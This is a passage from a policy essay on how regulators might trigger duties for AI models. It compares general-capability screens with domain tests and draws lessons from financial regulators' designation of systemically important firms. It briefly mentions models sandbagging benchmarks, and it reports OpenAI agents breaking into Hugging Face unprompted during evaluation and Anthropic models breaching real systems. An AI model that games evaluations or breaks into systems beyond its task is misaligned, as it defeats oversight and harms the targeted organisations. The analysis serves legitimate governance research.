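Each trigger misses models that the other catches, so regulators can combine them, and the errors depend on how they do so. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. Using the proportions for a loading of 0.8 in the earlier table, a general screen flags 9 of the dangerous models and 20 of the 90 harmless ones. A domain test then catches 90% of the dangerous models it examines and clears 95% of the harmless ones.

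| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Domain tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General screen alone | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| Domain test on every model | 9 | 4.5 | 100 |
| Screen, then test the models it flags | 8.1 | 1 | 29 |
| Flag a model if either one fires | 9.9 | 23.5 | 71 |

Under two-stage screening, the test is run only on the models the screen flagged. It catches 90% of the 9 dangerous ones, or 8.1, and wrongly flags 5% of the 20 harmless ones, or 1. If either trigger is enough, the 29 models the screen flagged are already covered, and only the other 71 need a test. The test has a 90% chance of catching the one dangerous model among them, which brings the expected total caught to 9.9. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 70 harmless ones, or 3.5, which brings the total wrongly flagged to 23.5.

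Two-stage screening requires 71 fewer tests than testing everything and misses 0.9 more dangerous models on average. If a thorough test costs $200,000, the saving is $14.2 million, or about $16 million for each extra dangerous model missed. Screening also avoids 3.5 false alarms. But the saving looks small if a missed model could cause billions of dollars of damage. In that case, a better reason for screening is that there may not be enough skilled evaluators to test 100 models.

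*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that its proposals could cover dangerous narrow systems by using one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, where meeting any one is enough. This is the last rule in the table, which catches the largest number of dangerous models but also burdens the largest number of harmless ones.

All these figures assume that the two triggers' errors are independent, meaning the domain test is as likely to catch a dangerous model the screen missed as one it flagged. In practice the errors may coincide. Suppose the screen and the test both miss the same one of the ten dangerous models. Screening then testing would catch 9 models instead of 8.1, because the test would miss none of the dangerous models the screen flagged. Flagging a model if either trigger fires would catch 9 instead of 9.9, because neither trigger would catch a dangerous model the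 other missed.

Two triggers are likely to make the same errors when both depend on the model's performance. Sandbagging could lower both a model's general benchmark score and its hacking score, but not its training compute. A compute screen and a domain test should therefore have fewer errors in common than two sets of benchmarks.

False alarms can also coincide. The general screen may flag a very capable but harmless model, which may then also do well on a domain test that is too easy. If all 4.5 of the domain test's expected false alarms fell among the 20 harmless models that the screen flags, two-stage screening would burden 4.5 harmless models instead of 1. Its only advantage over testing every model would then be that it requires fewer domain tests.

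### How likely danger must be to justify a flag

As with precautionary safeguards, the best choice depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the model has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has one of p × C_FN. A regulator should therefore flag it when:

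p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as flagging a safe one, the regulator should flag any model with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous.

The probabilities come from the invented numbers. If the regulator runs the domain test on every model, the two triggers sort the 100 models into four groups.

| Which triggers fire | Dangerous | Harmless | Probability of danger | A flag is worthwhile if a miss costs at least |
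|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.1 | 1 | 89% | 0.12 false alarms |
| Domain test only | 0.9 | 3.5 | 20% | 3.9 false alarms |
| General screen only | 0.9 | 19 | 4.5% | 21 false alarms |
| Neither | 0.1 | 66.5 | 0.15% | 665 false alarms |

If we ignore the cost of testing, the right way to combine the triggers depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and each way is right over some range. If a miss is twice as bad, the regulator should impose the duty only when both triggers fire. If it is ten times as bad, the regulator should use the domain test alone, and if it is a hundred times as bad, either trigger should be enough. Above 665 times, the duty should apply to every model, whether or not either trigger fires.

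Comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm quantifies the view that light duties can have crude triggers. For a notification duty, a miss could easily be a thousand times worse than a false alarm, which argues for a very broad trigger or for requiring notification from everyone. For a ban on release, the ratio is much smaller, so the regulator needs stronger evidence.

Regulators can also reduce the burden of false alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions triage, in which officials with technical knowledge can quickly exempt a model that meets a threshold. If exemptions cut the burden of a false alarm by four-fifths, a miss that was ten times as bad as a false alarm becomes fifty times as bad, and flagging a model when either trigger fires becomes the better rule.

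The bottom row of the table depends most on the assumption that the screen and the domain test miss dangerous models independently. If both miss the same dangerous model, the group that triggers neither contains one dangerous model instead of 0.1 on average. The probability that a model in that group is dangerous then rises from 0.15% to about 1.5%, and covering every model becomes worthwhile when a miss is about 67 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 665 times.

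## Hazards that no list contains

Two-stage screening assumes that evaluators have a test for the danger they are looking for. If nobody has identified the danger, there is no test, and some researchers think this alone justifies attaching certain duties to general capability. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some serious capabilities appear before anyone has named them as hazards or tested for them.
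2. A domain-specific trigger cannot fire for a hazard that nobody has named.
3. Unnamed hazards are likelier in models with greater general capability.
4. Some duties should therefore depend on general capability.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes an early, detailed version of this case. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and included Sara Hooker, who later criticised compute thresholds. The paper calls the first premise the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", and adds that a general model could be good at so many tasks that testing all of them is nearly impossible. It would require developers of such models to assess risks, let outside experts examine the model, and keep watching for new dangers after release. To identify the models in advance, it suggests a threshold of 10^26 operations as one option, but does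 not firmly recommend it. It also considers having an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but warns that the list might be too rigid for a fast-moving field, or that regulators might keep extending it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) draws the more drastic conclusion that training compute should be the primary trigger and that governments should be able to stop any training run above the threshold. Its reason is that dangerous-capability evaluations miss unknown kinds of failure. In aviation, by contrast, engineers can calculate risks from historical data and known kinds of failure. Broad capability tests would have a supporting role, with regulators adjusting the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance using less compute than before.

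The premises support the duties proposed in the first paper much better than they support a ban on training. They show that a very capable model might have an unknown danger, which is a good reason to look for one. Justifying a ban requires a higher probability of danger, and an argument about unknown hazards gives no way to estimate that probability.

### Do new abilities arrive without warning?

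Much of the support for the first premise comes from research on emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists 137 examples.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time. By contrast, loss, the general measure of prediction error, falls smoothly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues compare this contrast to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single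 day.

Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing in the abstract (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025) that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Steady gains on each part of a task can produce a jump in the whole, as in the example of a ten-step exploit. If models get each digit of a four-digit answer right independently, and their success rate per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95% as they grow, the share of fully correct answers rises from 6% to 41% to 81%. The ability seems to appear suddenly if a researcher marks only whole answers, but improves steadily if each digit earns credit.

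Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, doubt that partial credit measures the right thing. A model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one digit wrong, but is out by 7,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people usually care about the all-or-nothing measure, and that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. This applies to dangerous capabilities too, since an exploit that is 90% correct may not work at all.

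Later experiments suggest that the mirage explanation is incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on a continuous measure, the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once loss had fallen below a certain level. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), led by the same critic, found another obstacle to prediction. On a science benchmark, the probability that models gave to the correct answer rose reliably with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the score also compared the correct answer with the wrong options, as any multiple-choice test does, this was true of only 40%, even though the score was still continuous.

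Chance also affects which abilities a model acquires. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layer to random values in 80 different ways, and trained each version further on the same data. With one mixture of training data, some versions learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format and the others never did. A model three times the size learned the format every time. In experiments on simple arithmetic, the chance of success rose gradually with model size even when the most common result jumped. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar abrupt, random gains as even smaller models train.

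Some recent evidence counts against sudden jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang, who analysed two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The experiments on chance also used models far smaller than those that worry regulators, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times. If their finding holds for frontier models, testing one model would not rule out a hazard in another that the developer had trained in the same way.

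If every ability improves smoothly, a developer that gives partial credit on hacking tests may see a dangerous level approaching, but it can't do this for an ability nobody has thought to measure. The mirage argument therefore makes domain-specific triggers more attractive for known hazards, but it does little to weaken the case for using general-capability triggers to catch unknown ones.

An ability can also go undiscovered for a long time, which supports the first premise even if abilities develop gradually. Ganguli and colleagues point out that whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone gives the model the right input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss anything. Users also discovered that models reason much better when told to work step by step. In both cases the model was already in use, and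 the developers' tests had not revealed everything it could do.

### How many unnamed hazards a general trigger would catch

The second premise is almost true by definition, though a test for one hazard can accidentally flag a model that has a different one. In the invented example with 100 models, suppose ten have a second dangerous capability for which no test exists. The table compares the general screen with the domain test for the first hazard, assuming the two hazards are related only through their dependence on general capability.

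| How the second hazard relates to general capability | Caught by the general screen | Caught by the first hazard's test |
|---|---|---|
| As closely as the first (a loading of 0.8) | 9 of 10 | About 4 of 10 |
| Not at all (a loading of 0) | 2.9 of 10 | About 1.4 of 10 |

The general screen does better than the domain test in both rows, partly because it flags 29 models and the domain test flags only about 13. In the bottom row, the general screen still does no better than chance. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, and nobody can measure how closely an unnamed hazard follows general capability.

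Models trained with more compute tend to do more things and do them better, and Anderljung and colleagues infer from this a link between general capability and unlisted hazards. Claude Mythos Preview fits this pattern, since Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to general improvements. But the link may not hold when the danger lies in what a model is inclined to do. *PropensityBench* found almost no correlation between general capability and safe behaviour, so screening models by general capability might do little better than chance at finding those with a harmful disposition that nobody has named.

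Catching a model here only means that a duty applies to it. If the duty is to search for unknown dangers, and a search has a 30% chance of finding one that exists, the regulator learns of an average of 2.7 of the ten dangerous models in the top row.

### Checking the lists against events

Events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often lists miss a hazard. The examples in *Frontier AI Regulation* were biological and chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, cyberattack and evasion of human control. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the tracked categories to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and created "research categories" for risks that did not yet meet the criteria for tracking, including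 long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards.

| Event or finding | Position on these lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra exploit previously unknown software flaws | All three include cyberattack | Listed |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | Cyberattack listed; undermining safeguards only a research category in 2025 | Half-listed |
| Anthropic's models breach real systems during evaluations | As above | Half-listed |
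| Studies find chatbots highly persuasive | OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025 | Listed, then removed |
| A chatbot allegedly encourages a teenager's suicide | Far below the scale of harm these lists address | Absent |

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the most informative case. The lists already included the risk that AI might break into a company's computers, but the usual threat model involved an outsider misusing a released model. In this incident, the developer's own agents broke in before any release, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical.

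A duty to monitor every highly capable model from the start of training would have covered these agents without anyone having to predict what they would do. OpenAI has since moved in this direction, citing growing risks as its models gain more powerful cyber capabilities (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). By November, the company was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*).

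The last row of the table refers to an August 2025 lawsuit in which parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their sixteen-year-old son's suicide. None of the three lists covered this kind of harm, but the case is poor evidence for general-capability triggers because a less capable chatbot could do the same damage. A trigger based on reach would suit this kind of harm better.

None of the large-scale dangers in the table was wholly new to the people who wrote the lists. They were surprised by who carried out an attack and at what stage of development. This supports the first premise less than its defenders might expect, although the record covers only two years, and people may notice mainly the harms they already have a name for.

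### Persuasion and the choice of a list

A hazard can also be missing from a list because someone removed it. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mostly apply after release, so the company would no longer test new models for persuasive ability beforehand.

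In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also be beneficial. In one study, conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

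European officials had a similar argument over the Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act. Some members of the European Parliament objected when a draft made tests for disinformation voluntary, and the final Code lists harmful manipulation as a risk. Two lists from the same year that cover some of the same models therefore differ on whether to include persuasion.

According to Goldman and Kahn, studies have found chatbots highly persuasive, so researchers can measure this ability in at least some settings. Persuasion may still not meet OpenAI's other criteria, one of which requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda that slowly erodes trust in elections could be very damaging and still fail that condition.

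A general trigger would not have settled this disagreement, because someone still has to decide whether an ability is dangerous enough to require safeguards. General categories also leave room for choice. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a "frontier" model.

### Looking without knowing where

Critics can fairly object that a general trigger gives a developer reason to look for danger but doesn't show where to look. Even without knowing where, a developer can protect a model from theft, monitor its agents and release it in stages, all of which help against many dangers, including ones nobody has named. Anderljung and colleagues also recommend that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, so that any surprise is likely to be smaller.

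However, a staged release can miss rare abilities. Suppose one user in 50,000 would stumble on a dangerous ability. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 2% chance of revealing it, while in a release to a million, about 20 users would find it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly said that some of a model's abilities come to light only after a million people have used it. By then it may be too late, especially if the developer has published the model's parameters and cannot recall them.

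Duties without a named harm are also hard to comply with and hard to contest. A company ordered to prevent "unknown serious risks" can't know when it has done enough, much like Schauer's driver facing an officer told only to ensure safe driving. The best reply is to define the duty by what the developer must do. A rule could require the developer to give outside experts a set amount of time with the model, record what they tried, and repeat the assessment when new information appears. The regulator could then penalise a company for failing to search, but not for missing something nobody foresaw. This makes the duty easier to enforce, but companies may carry out the required search without much curiosity.

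Small models can surprise people too. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidates when researchers directed it to look for toxic molecules. They leave such narrow models to other laws because the developers usually intend or foresee the harm. That reasoning doesn't cover small general models, which may acquire a dangerous ability by luck. If a small model has a 1% chance of acquiring some dangerous ability and a large one has a 90% chance, and developers train 300 small models and five large ones, about three small models and between four and five large ones will have it. A search of only the large models would almost certainly include one with the ability, and regulators could then test smaller models for it. But that search alone would not find the three small models, and one of them might appear before any of the large ones.

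### Searches, incident reports and alerts

Lawmakers have several ways to find hazards missing from a list, but only open-ended risk identification aims to find them before they cause any trouble. Developers and outside experts search a model for dangers without working from a fixed list. This takes a lot of skilled labour, so it makes sense to require it only of models that meet a general trigger. The search also achieves little if its findings don't lead to action. OpenAI had identified undermining safeguards as a research category more than a year before the Hugging Face incident, but had set no threshold for it that would have required extra protections.

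Incident reporting depends less on foresight, because events reveal the hazard. It works only after something has gone wrong, so it is most useful when the first incident is small. Sharing reports lets other developers check for the same problem. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A reporting rule limited to released models or to a fixed set of harms would miss such incidents.

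Experts outside the company can also raise an alarm, as the EU AI Act allows its scientific panel to do. They don't lose money when a release is delayed, and they can flag a model that falls below any numerical threshold, which partly addresses the problem of small models. But they can assess only what they have access to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and no outside panel was monitoring them there.

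## Size and activity in the designation of systemically important financial firms

Since the crisis of 2007–08, financial regulators have argued over a choice much like the one between general and domain-specific triggers. When a large financial firm fails, its lenders lose money, other lenders become nervous, and healthy businesses may be unable to borrow. Regulators call this danger systemic risk, a narrower use of the term than the EU AI Act's. They can try to reduce it by supervising firms that are large and closely connected to others. They can also regulate the activities that spread losses, such as borrowing overnight to buy assets that are hard to sell, whoever carries them out.

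The case of the insurance group AIG can be used to argue for regulating either activities or firms. Before the crisis, one of its units sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, on about half a trillion dollars of debt. When the housing market fell, AIG couldn't provide the collateral its customers demanded, and the US government committed about $180 billion to rescue it. A rule about the activity could have required every seller of swaps to set money aside. Under a rule about the firm, a single supervisor could have monitored the whole group, including its losses from lending out securities.

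A firm's size, like a model's general capability, is a broad proxy for the damage it could do. A firm's activities are less like a model's dangerous capabilities, because they are things the firm already does rather than things it could do. Activity rules in finance are closer to laws about particular uses of AI, such as hiring.

### The $50 billion line for banks

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, started with a size threshold. Companies that owned banks and had at least $50 billion in assets faced more rigorous standards than smaller ones (JD Supra, 2012). In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply stricter standards to companies with at least $100 billion where it saw a need.

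Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $212 billion at the end of 2022, which put it in the range where the Federal Reserve had discretion. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all the bank's deposits because it feared the panic would spread.

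The $250 billion threshold produced something close to a false negative, because a bank below it still needed a systemic rescue. But the Federal Reserve could have imposed stricter rules on a bank of this size and chose lighter ones. Applying stricter rules to more banks might not have been enough either. The most severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a crisis, assumed that interest rates would fall. A bank whose main weakness was rising rates could have passed.

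The rules also lagged behind the bank's growth. The Federal Reserve measured size as an average over four quarters and then allowed time to comply, so the bank would not have faced its first full stress test until 2024. If a firm's assets are $60 billion, $80 billion, $100 billion and $120 billion in successive quarters, its average is $90 billion, which is $30 billion below its current size. An AI trigger based on last year's revenue would lag in the same way.

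### A screen for companies that are not banks

Dodd-Frank also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs. FSOC can place a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, under the Federal Reserve's supervision. According to FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), the law allows this if either serious financial distress at the company or the nature, size, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could threaten US financial stability. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the chair.

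The 2012 rule set up three stages of review, each using more information than the last. At Stage 1, a company went forward if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met any one of five other thresholds.

| Measure | Threshold | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default swaps on the company | $30 billion | How much other firms have staked on whether it defaults |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | What it owes on contracts tied to other prices |
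| Total debt | $20 billion | How much its lenders could lose |
| Leverage | Assets 15 times equity | How small a loss would wipe out its owners' stake |
| Short-term debt | 10% of assets | How much lenders could demand back within a year |

Suppose an insurer has $80 billion in assets, $8 billion in equity and $15 billion in debt, of which $9 billion falls due within a year. Its leverage of 10 to 1 and its total debt are below the thresholds, but its short-term debt is 11.25% of its assets, so it advances to Stage 2. A company with $45 billion in assets and leverage of 30 to 1 does not advance, although a fall of about 3.3% in the value of its assets would wipe out its equity.

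FSOC's *Staff Guidance Methodologies Relating to Stage 1 Thresholds* (2015) describes the Stage 1 screen as uniform, transparent and easy for anyone to calculate. The Council counted a company's subsidiaries together, so a firm could not escape the screen by splitting up. The Council would then examine the company's circumstances at Stage 2, mostly using information that regulators already had, and ask the company for more at Stage 3.

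Commenters asked for different thresholds for each industry. FSOC refused, because many companies work in several industries and the later stages could consider such differences. It also refused to raise the thresholds automatically with inflation or economic growth, since the adjusted thresholds might no longer indicate danger, and promised to review them at least every five years instead. Some companies wanted averages over several periods, so that one unusual quarter would not push them over a threshold. FSOC chose to use the latest data every quarter and to leave unusual events to Stage 2. For overseeing a fast-growing firm, using the latest data is better than the averaging that applied to Silicon Valley Bank.

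The Council also tested whether its thresholds would have caught the companies that got into serious trouble in 2007 and 2008, using figures from just before the crisis and from several years earlier. Some commenters objected that past failures were not enough to justify the thresholds, and the Council replied that it had also used other methods.

The screen was weakest for hedge funds and private equity firms, on which FSOC acknowledged having less data than on other companies. FSOC also kept the power to review, for any reason, a company that had not met the thresholds. In *FSOC Issues Staff Guidance Regarding Methodology Determinations for Stage 1 Thresholds*, Steven Lofchie argues that this discretion leaves the whole process outside objective law. He also thinks it improper to regulate a company because other firms trade swaps that refer to it. This second objection is weaker, since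 the screen is meant to find companies whose failure would hurt others, and those trades are evidence of who would be hurt. But a company can't control them, so it may not be able to tell in advance when it will cross the swaps threshold.

### Four designations and a lawsuit

The Council used its power on four companies, and all four had escaped by the end of 2018.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
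|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote after the group had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote after the company had sold most of its business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court judgment |

After its designation, GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, more than halved its assets, relied much less on short-term borrowing, and stopped lending to US consumers and small businesses. The Council then agreed that the company's distress would no longer threaten the financial system. From a regulator's point of view, the trigger succeeded because it gave the company a reason to remove the features that made it dangerous. But GE Capital sold many of its loans and businesses to other financial firms, which continued the activities.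 Whether the system became safer depends on how well those buyers could absorb losses.

MetLife, a large life insurer, challenged its designation in court instead. Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned it on March 30, 2016. She found that the Council had departed from its own 2012 guidance without explanation by assuming that MetLife was in distress rather than assessing how vulnerable it was, and that the Council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the case in 2018.

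The dispute was about whether a trigger should measure only the damage a failure would do or also its probability. Suppose that distress at an insurer would cost the economy $200 billion, and that designation reduces the yearly chance of distress by a fifth. Designation then prevents an expected loss of $400 million a year if the initial chance is 1%, but only $80 million if it is 0.2%. If designation costs $300 million a year, it is worthwhile only in the first case, although distress would do the same damage in both.

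The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decides which banks to cover based on the impact of a bank's failure and deliberately leaves out how likely the bank is to fail (*Global systemically important banks*). Capability thresholds for AI models likewise leave out the probability of harm. If an AI law lets an authority designate individual developers but does not specify whether the authority must estimate that probability, a designation could face a legal challenge like MetLife's.

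### Activities first, firms again, activities first

The law governing these designations stayed the same, but how the Council applied it changed with the administration. FSOC (2026) describes the Council's 2019 and 2023 guidance and a March 2026 proposal to return largely to the 2019 version.

| Question | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the Council try activity rules first? | Yes | No | Yes |
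| Must benefits justify costs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it assess how likely distress is? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat to stability? | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of finance's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

One argument for starting with activities is fairness. If the Council designates only one of two companies that sell the same product, the other gains an advantage and the product remains just as risky. A rule about the product treats both companies alike. Existing regulators also tend to know more than the Council about the companies and markets they oversee. Under the 2019 guidance, the Council expected to consider designation only in rare cases, for example when no financial regulator had authority over the activity.

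The 2023 guidance dropped the rule that put activities first so that the Council could respond to a threat wherever it came from. The strongest reason for the change is that the Council has little power over activities. It can recommend stricter standards to the responsible agencies, but it can't compel them to act, whereas designating a company brings binding supervision. If the agencies move slowly or disagree, putting activities first may leave a dangerous company without that supervision for years.

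The 2026 proposal tries to reduce that delay. The Council could write to an agency about a risk and ask it to explain by a set date what it planned to do and when. Before designating a company, the Council would also identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the threat. GE Capital had to work out such steps for itself. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) nonetheless concludes that the proposal makes the path to designation longer and narrower. A company facing designation would gain several chances to argue that someone else should act first.

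Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) traces the cost and likelihood tests to both the MetLife judgment and the 2019 guidance. The Council proposes to estimate the likelihood of a company's distress assuming a weak economy and stress across the whole industry, and to use that estimate to judge how much designation would help. It does not propose to show that distress is reasonably likely, because financial failures are hard to predict. The compromise is reasonable, since a company that looks safe in good times may be much less safe in a crisis, when its failure would do the most damage.

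The Council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At its meeting on September 29, it voted only on its budget and the minutes of its previous meeting (Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026)).

International insurance regulation also moved away from lists of large firms. In 2013, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, named nine global systemically important insurers. It ended that list in 2022 and relied instead on the Holistic Framework, which the International Association of Insurance Supervisors had adopted in 2019. Under the framework, supervisors monitor individual insurers and the whole industry for activities that could spread losses, and can apply measures to any insurer that needs them.

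According to the FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025), the board still supports the framework but also publishes a list of insurers that must plan for their own orderly failure. An activity rule can limit how much insurers lend or borrow, but someone still has to decide which companies need a plan for winding them up. The choice between targeting firms and targeting activities therefore depends partly on the duty being imposed, as it does with AI triggers.

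### The Basel score

For banks, regulators kept the list of firms but stopped relying on size alone. The Basel method gives each bank a score in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, complexity, and how hard it would be for others to replace the bank's services. A bank's score for each indicator is its share of the total for a sample of large banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount / total for all banks in the sample)

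A bank with 3% of the sample's total for an indicator scores 300 basis points on it. Each category score is the average of its indicator scores, which is weighted only in the replaceability category. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, and banks with an overall score above 130 go on the list.

Size is a category with a single indicator, so a bank with s percent of the sample's total size gets 100 × s basis points for size, which adds 20 × s to its overall score. A bank that scored nothing in the other categories would need 6.5% of the total size to reach an overall score of 130 basis points. A bank with a 1.3% share in every category would get the same score.

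| Bank | Size | Cross-border | Connections | Hard to replace | Complexity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large domestic lender | 500 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 116 |
| Mid-sized trading bank | 150 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| Payments specialist | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3,000, capped at 500 | 0 | 118 |

The domestic lender is more than three times as large as the trading bank, but only the trading bank is on the list. The five categories are meant to produce this result, because a firm with many cross-border contracts is harder to close without hurting others.

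The Basel score misses the payments specialist because one of its categories is capped. In 2013, the Basel Committee found that banks dominating payments, custody (holding securities for others) or underwriting scored higher than it had intended, so it capped the replaceability category at 500 basis points. Without the cap, the specialist would score 618, enough for the fifth and highest band. The cap means the category can add at most 100 points to the overall score, so even a bank that handled every payment in the sample could not reach the cutoff on payments alone. Like a general-capability score, the Basel score misses specialists because it is an average.

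Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cutoff, but the Committee expects them to do so only in rare cases and with documented evidence. To guard against possible bias, a bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while foreign supervisors need a stronger justification to raise it than to lower it. AI developers that interpret their own dangerous-capability tests have the same conflict of interest as a home supervisor, but usually face no such rule.

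Size also matters more than its 20% weight suggests, because it largely determines which banks the Committee scores. The sample consists mainly of the world's 75 largest banks, along with those already on the list and any that national supervisors add.

Because each score is a share of a total, a bank's score can change when other banks change. The Basel Committee notes that correcting one bank's data alters the score of every bank in the sample. If every bank doubled its risky lending, the system would be more dangerous, but no score would change and no more banks would cross the cutoff, which has been fixed since the end of 2012. Similarly, an AI trigger that covers models within a year of the best would cover no more models if all of them became more dangerous together.

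The duties rise in steps. Each band is 100 points wide and adds a requirement for capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that the FSB's November 2026 list has 29 banks. BNP Paribas moved up a band, which raises its extra capital from 1.5% to 2%, while the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to 1%. Only JPMorgan Chase has to hold 2.5%. These percentages apply to assets weighted by risk, so an increase of half a percentage point means $500 million more capital for every $100 billion of such assets.

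According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), complexity had the strongest effect on this year's changes in banks' scores. The article also says that regulators try to keep the highest band, at 3.5%, empty to discourage banks from growing into it. Graduated bands like these weaken the incentive to stop just below a line, since crossing one raises a bank's capital requirement by half a percentage point rather than imposing an entire set of new duties. Most AI triggers have only one or two thresholds, so a developer just above one can face far more work than a developer just below it.

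Credit Suisse was on the list when it lost its customers' confidence in March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over. The trigger had correctly covered a bank whose failure would be dangerous, but the duties that came with designation were not enough to keep the bank going.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Finance offers some support for regulating AI developers as companies, since financial supervisors have long examined whole firms rather than single products. The Council's 2012 screen is also a practical example of a general trigger that leads to closer review. But financial regulators have advantages that AI regulators lack.

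Bank losses are measured in money, so a regulator can add them up, compare them across firms and weigh them against the cost of a rule. Every indicator in the Basel score is an amount in euros taken from banks' existing accounts, and large banks have to publish the figures. AI capability has no such unit, so a regulator can't say what share of the world's hacking ability one model has. The harm from an engineered disease is also much harder to express in dollars than the loss on a bond.

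Finance also has a long record of failures, so the Council could check its thresholds against dozens of firms that collapsed or nearly did. It can also use established statistical models to estimate a company's chance of distress. Nobody can test a threshold of 10^25 FLOP against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none on the scale these rules address. A cost-benefit test like the one the Council proposes would therefore be far harder to meet for AI, and a court that required one might in effect prevent a regulator from acting until after the first disaster.

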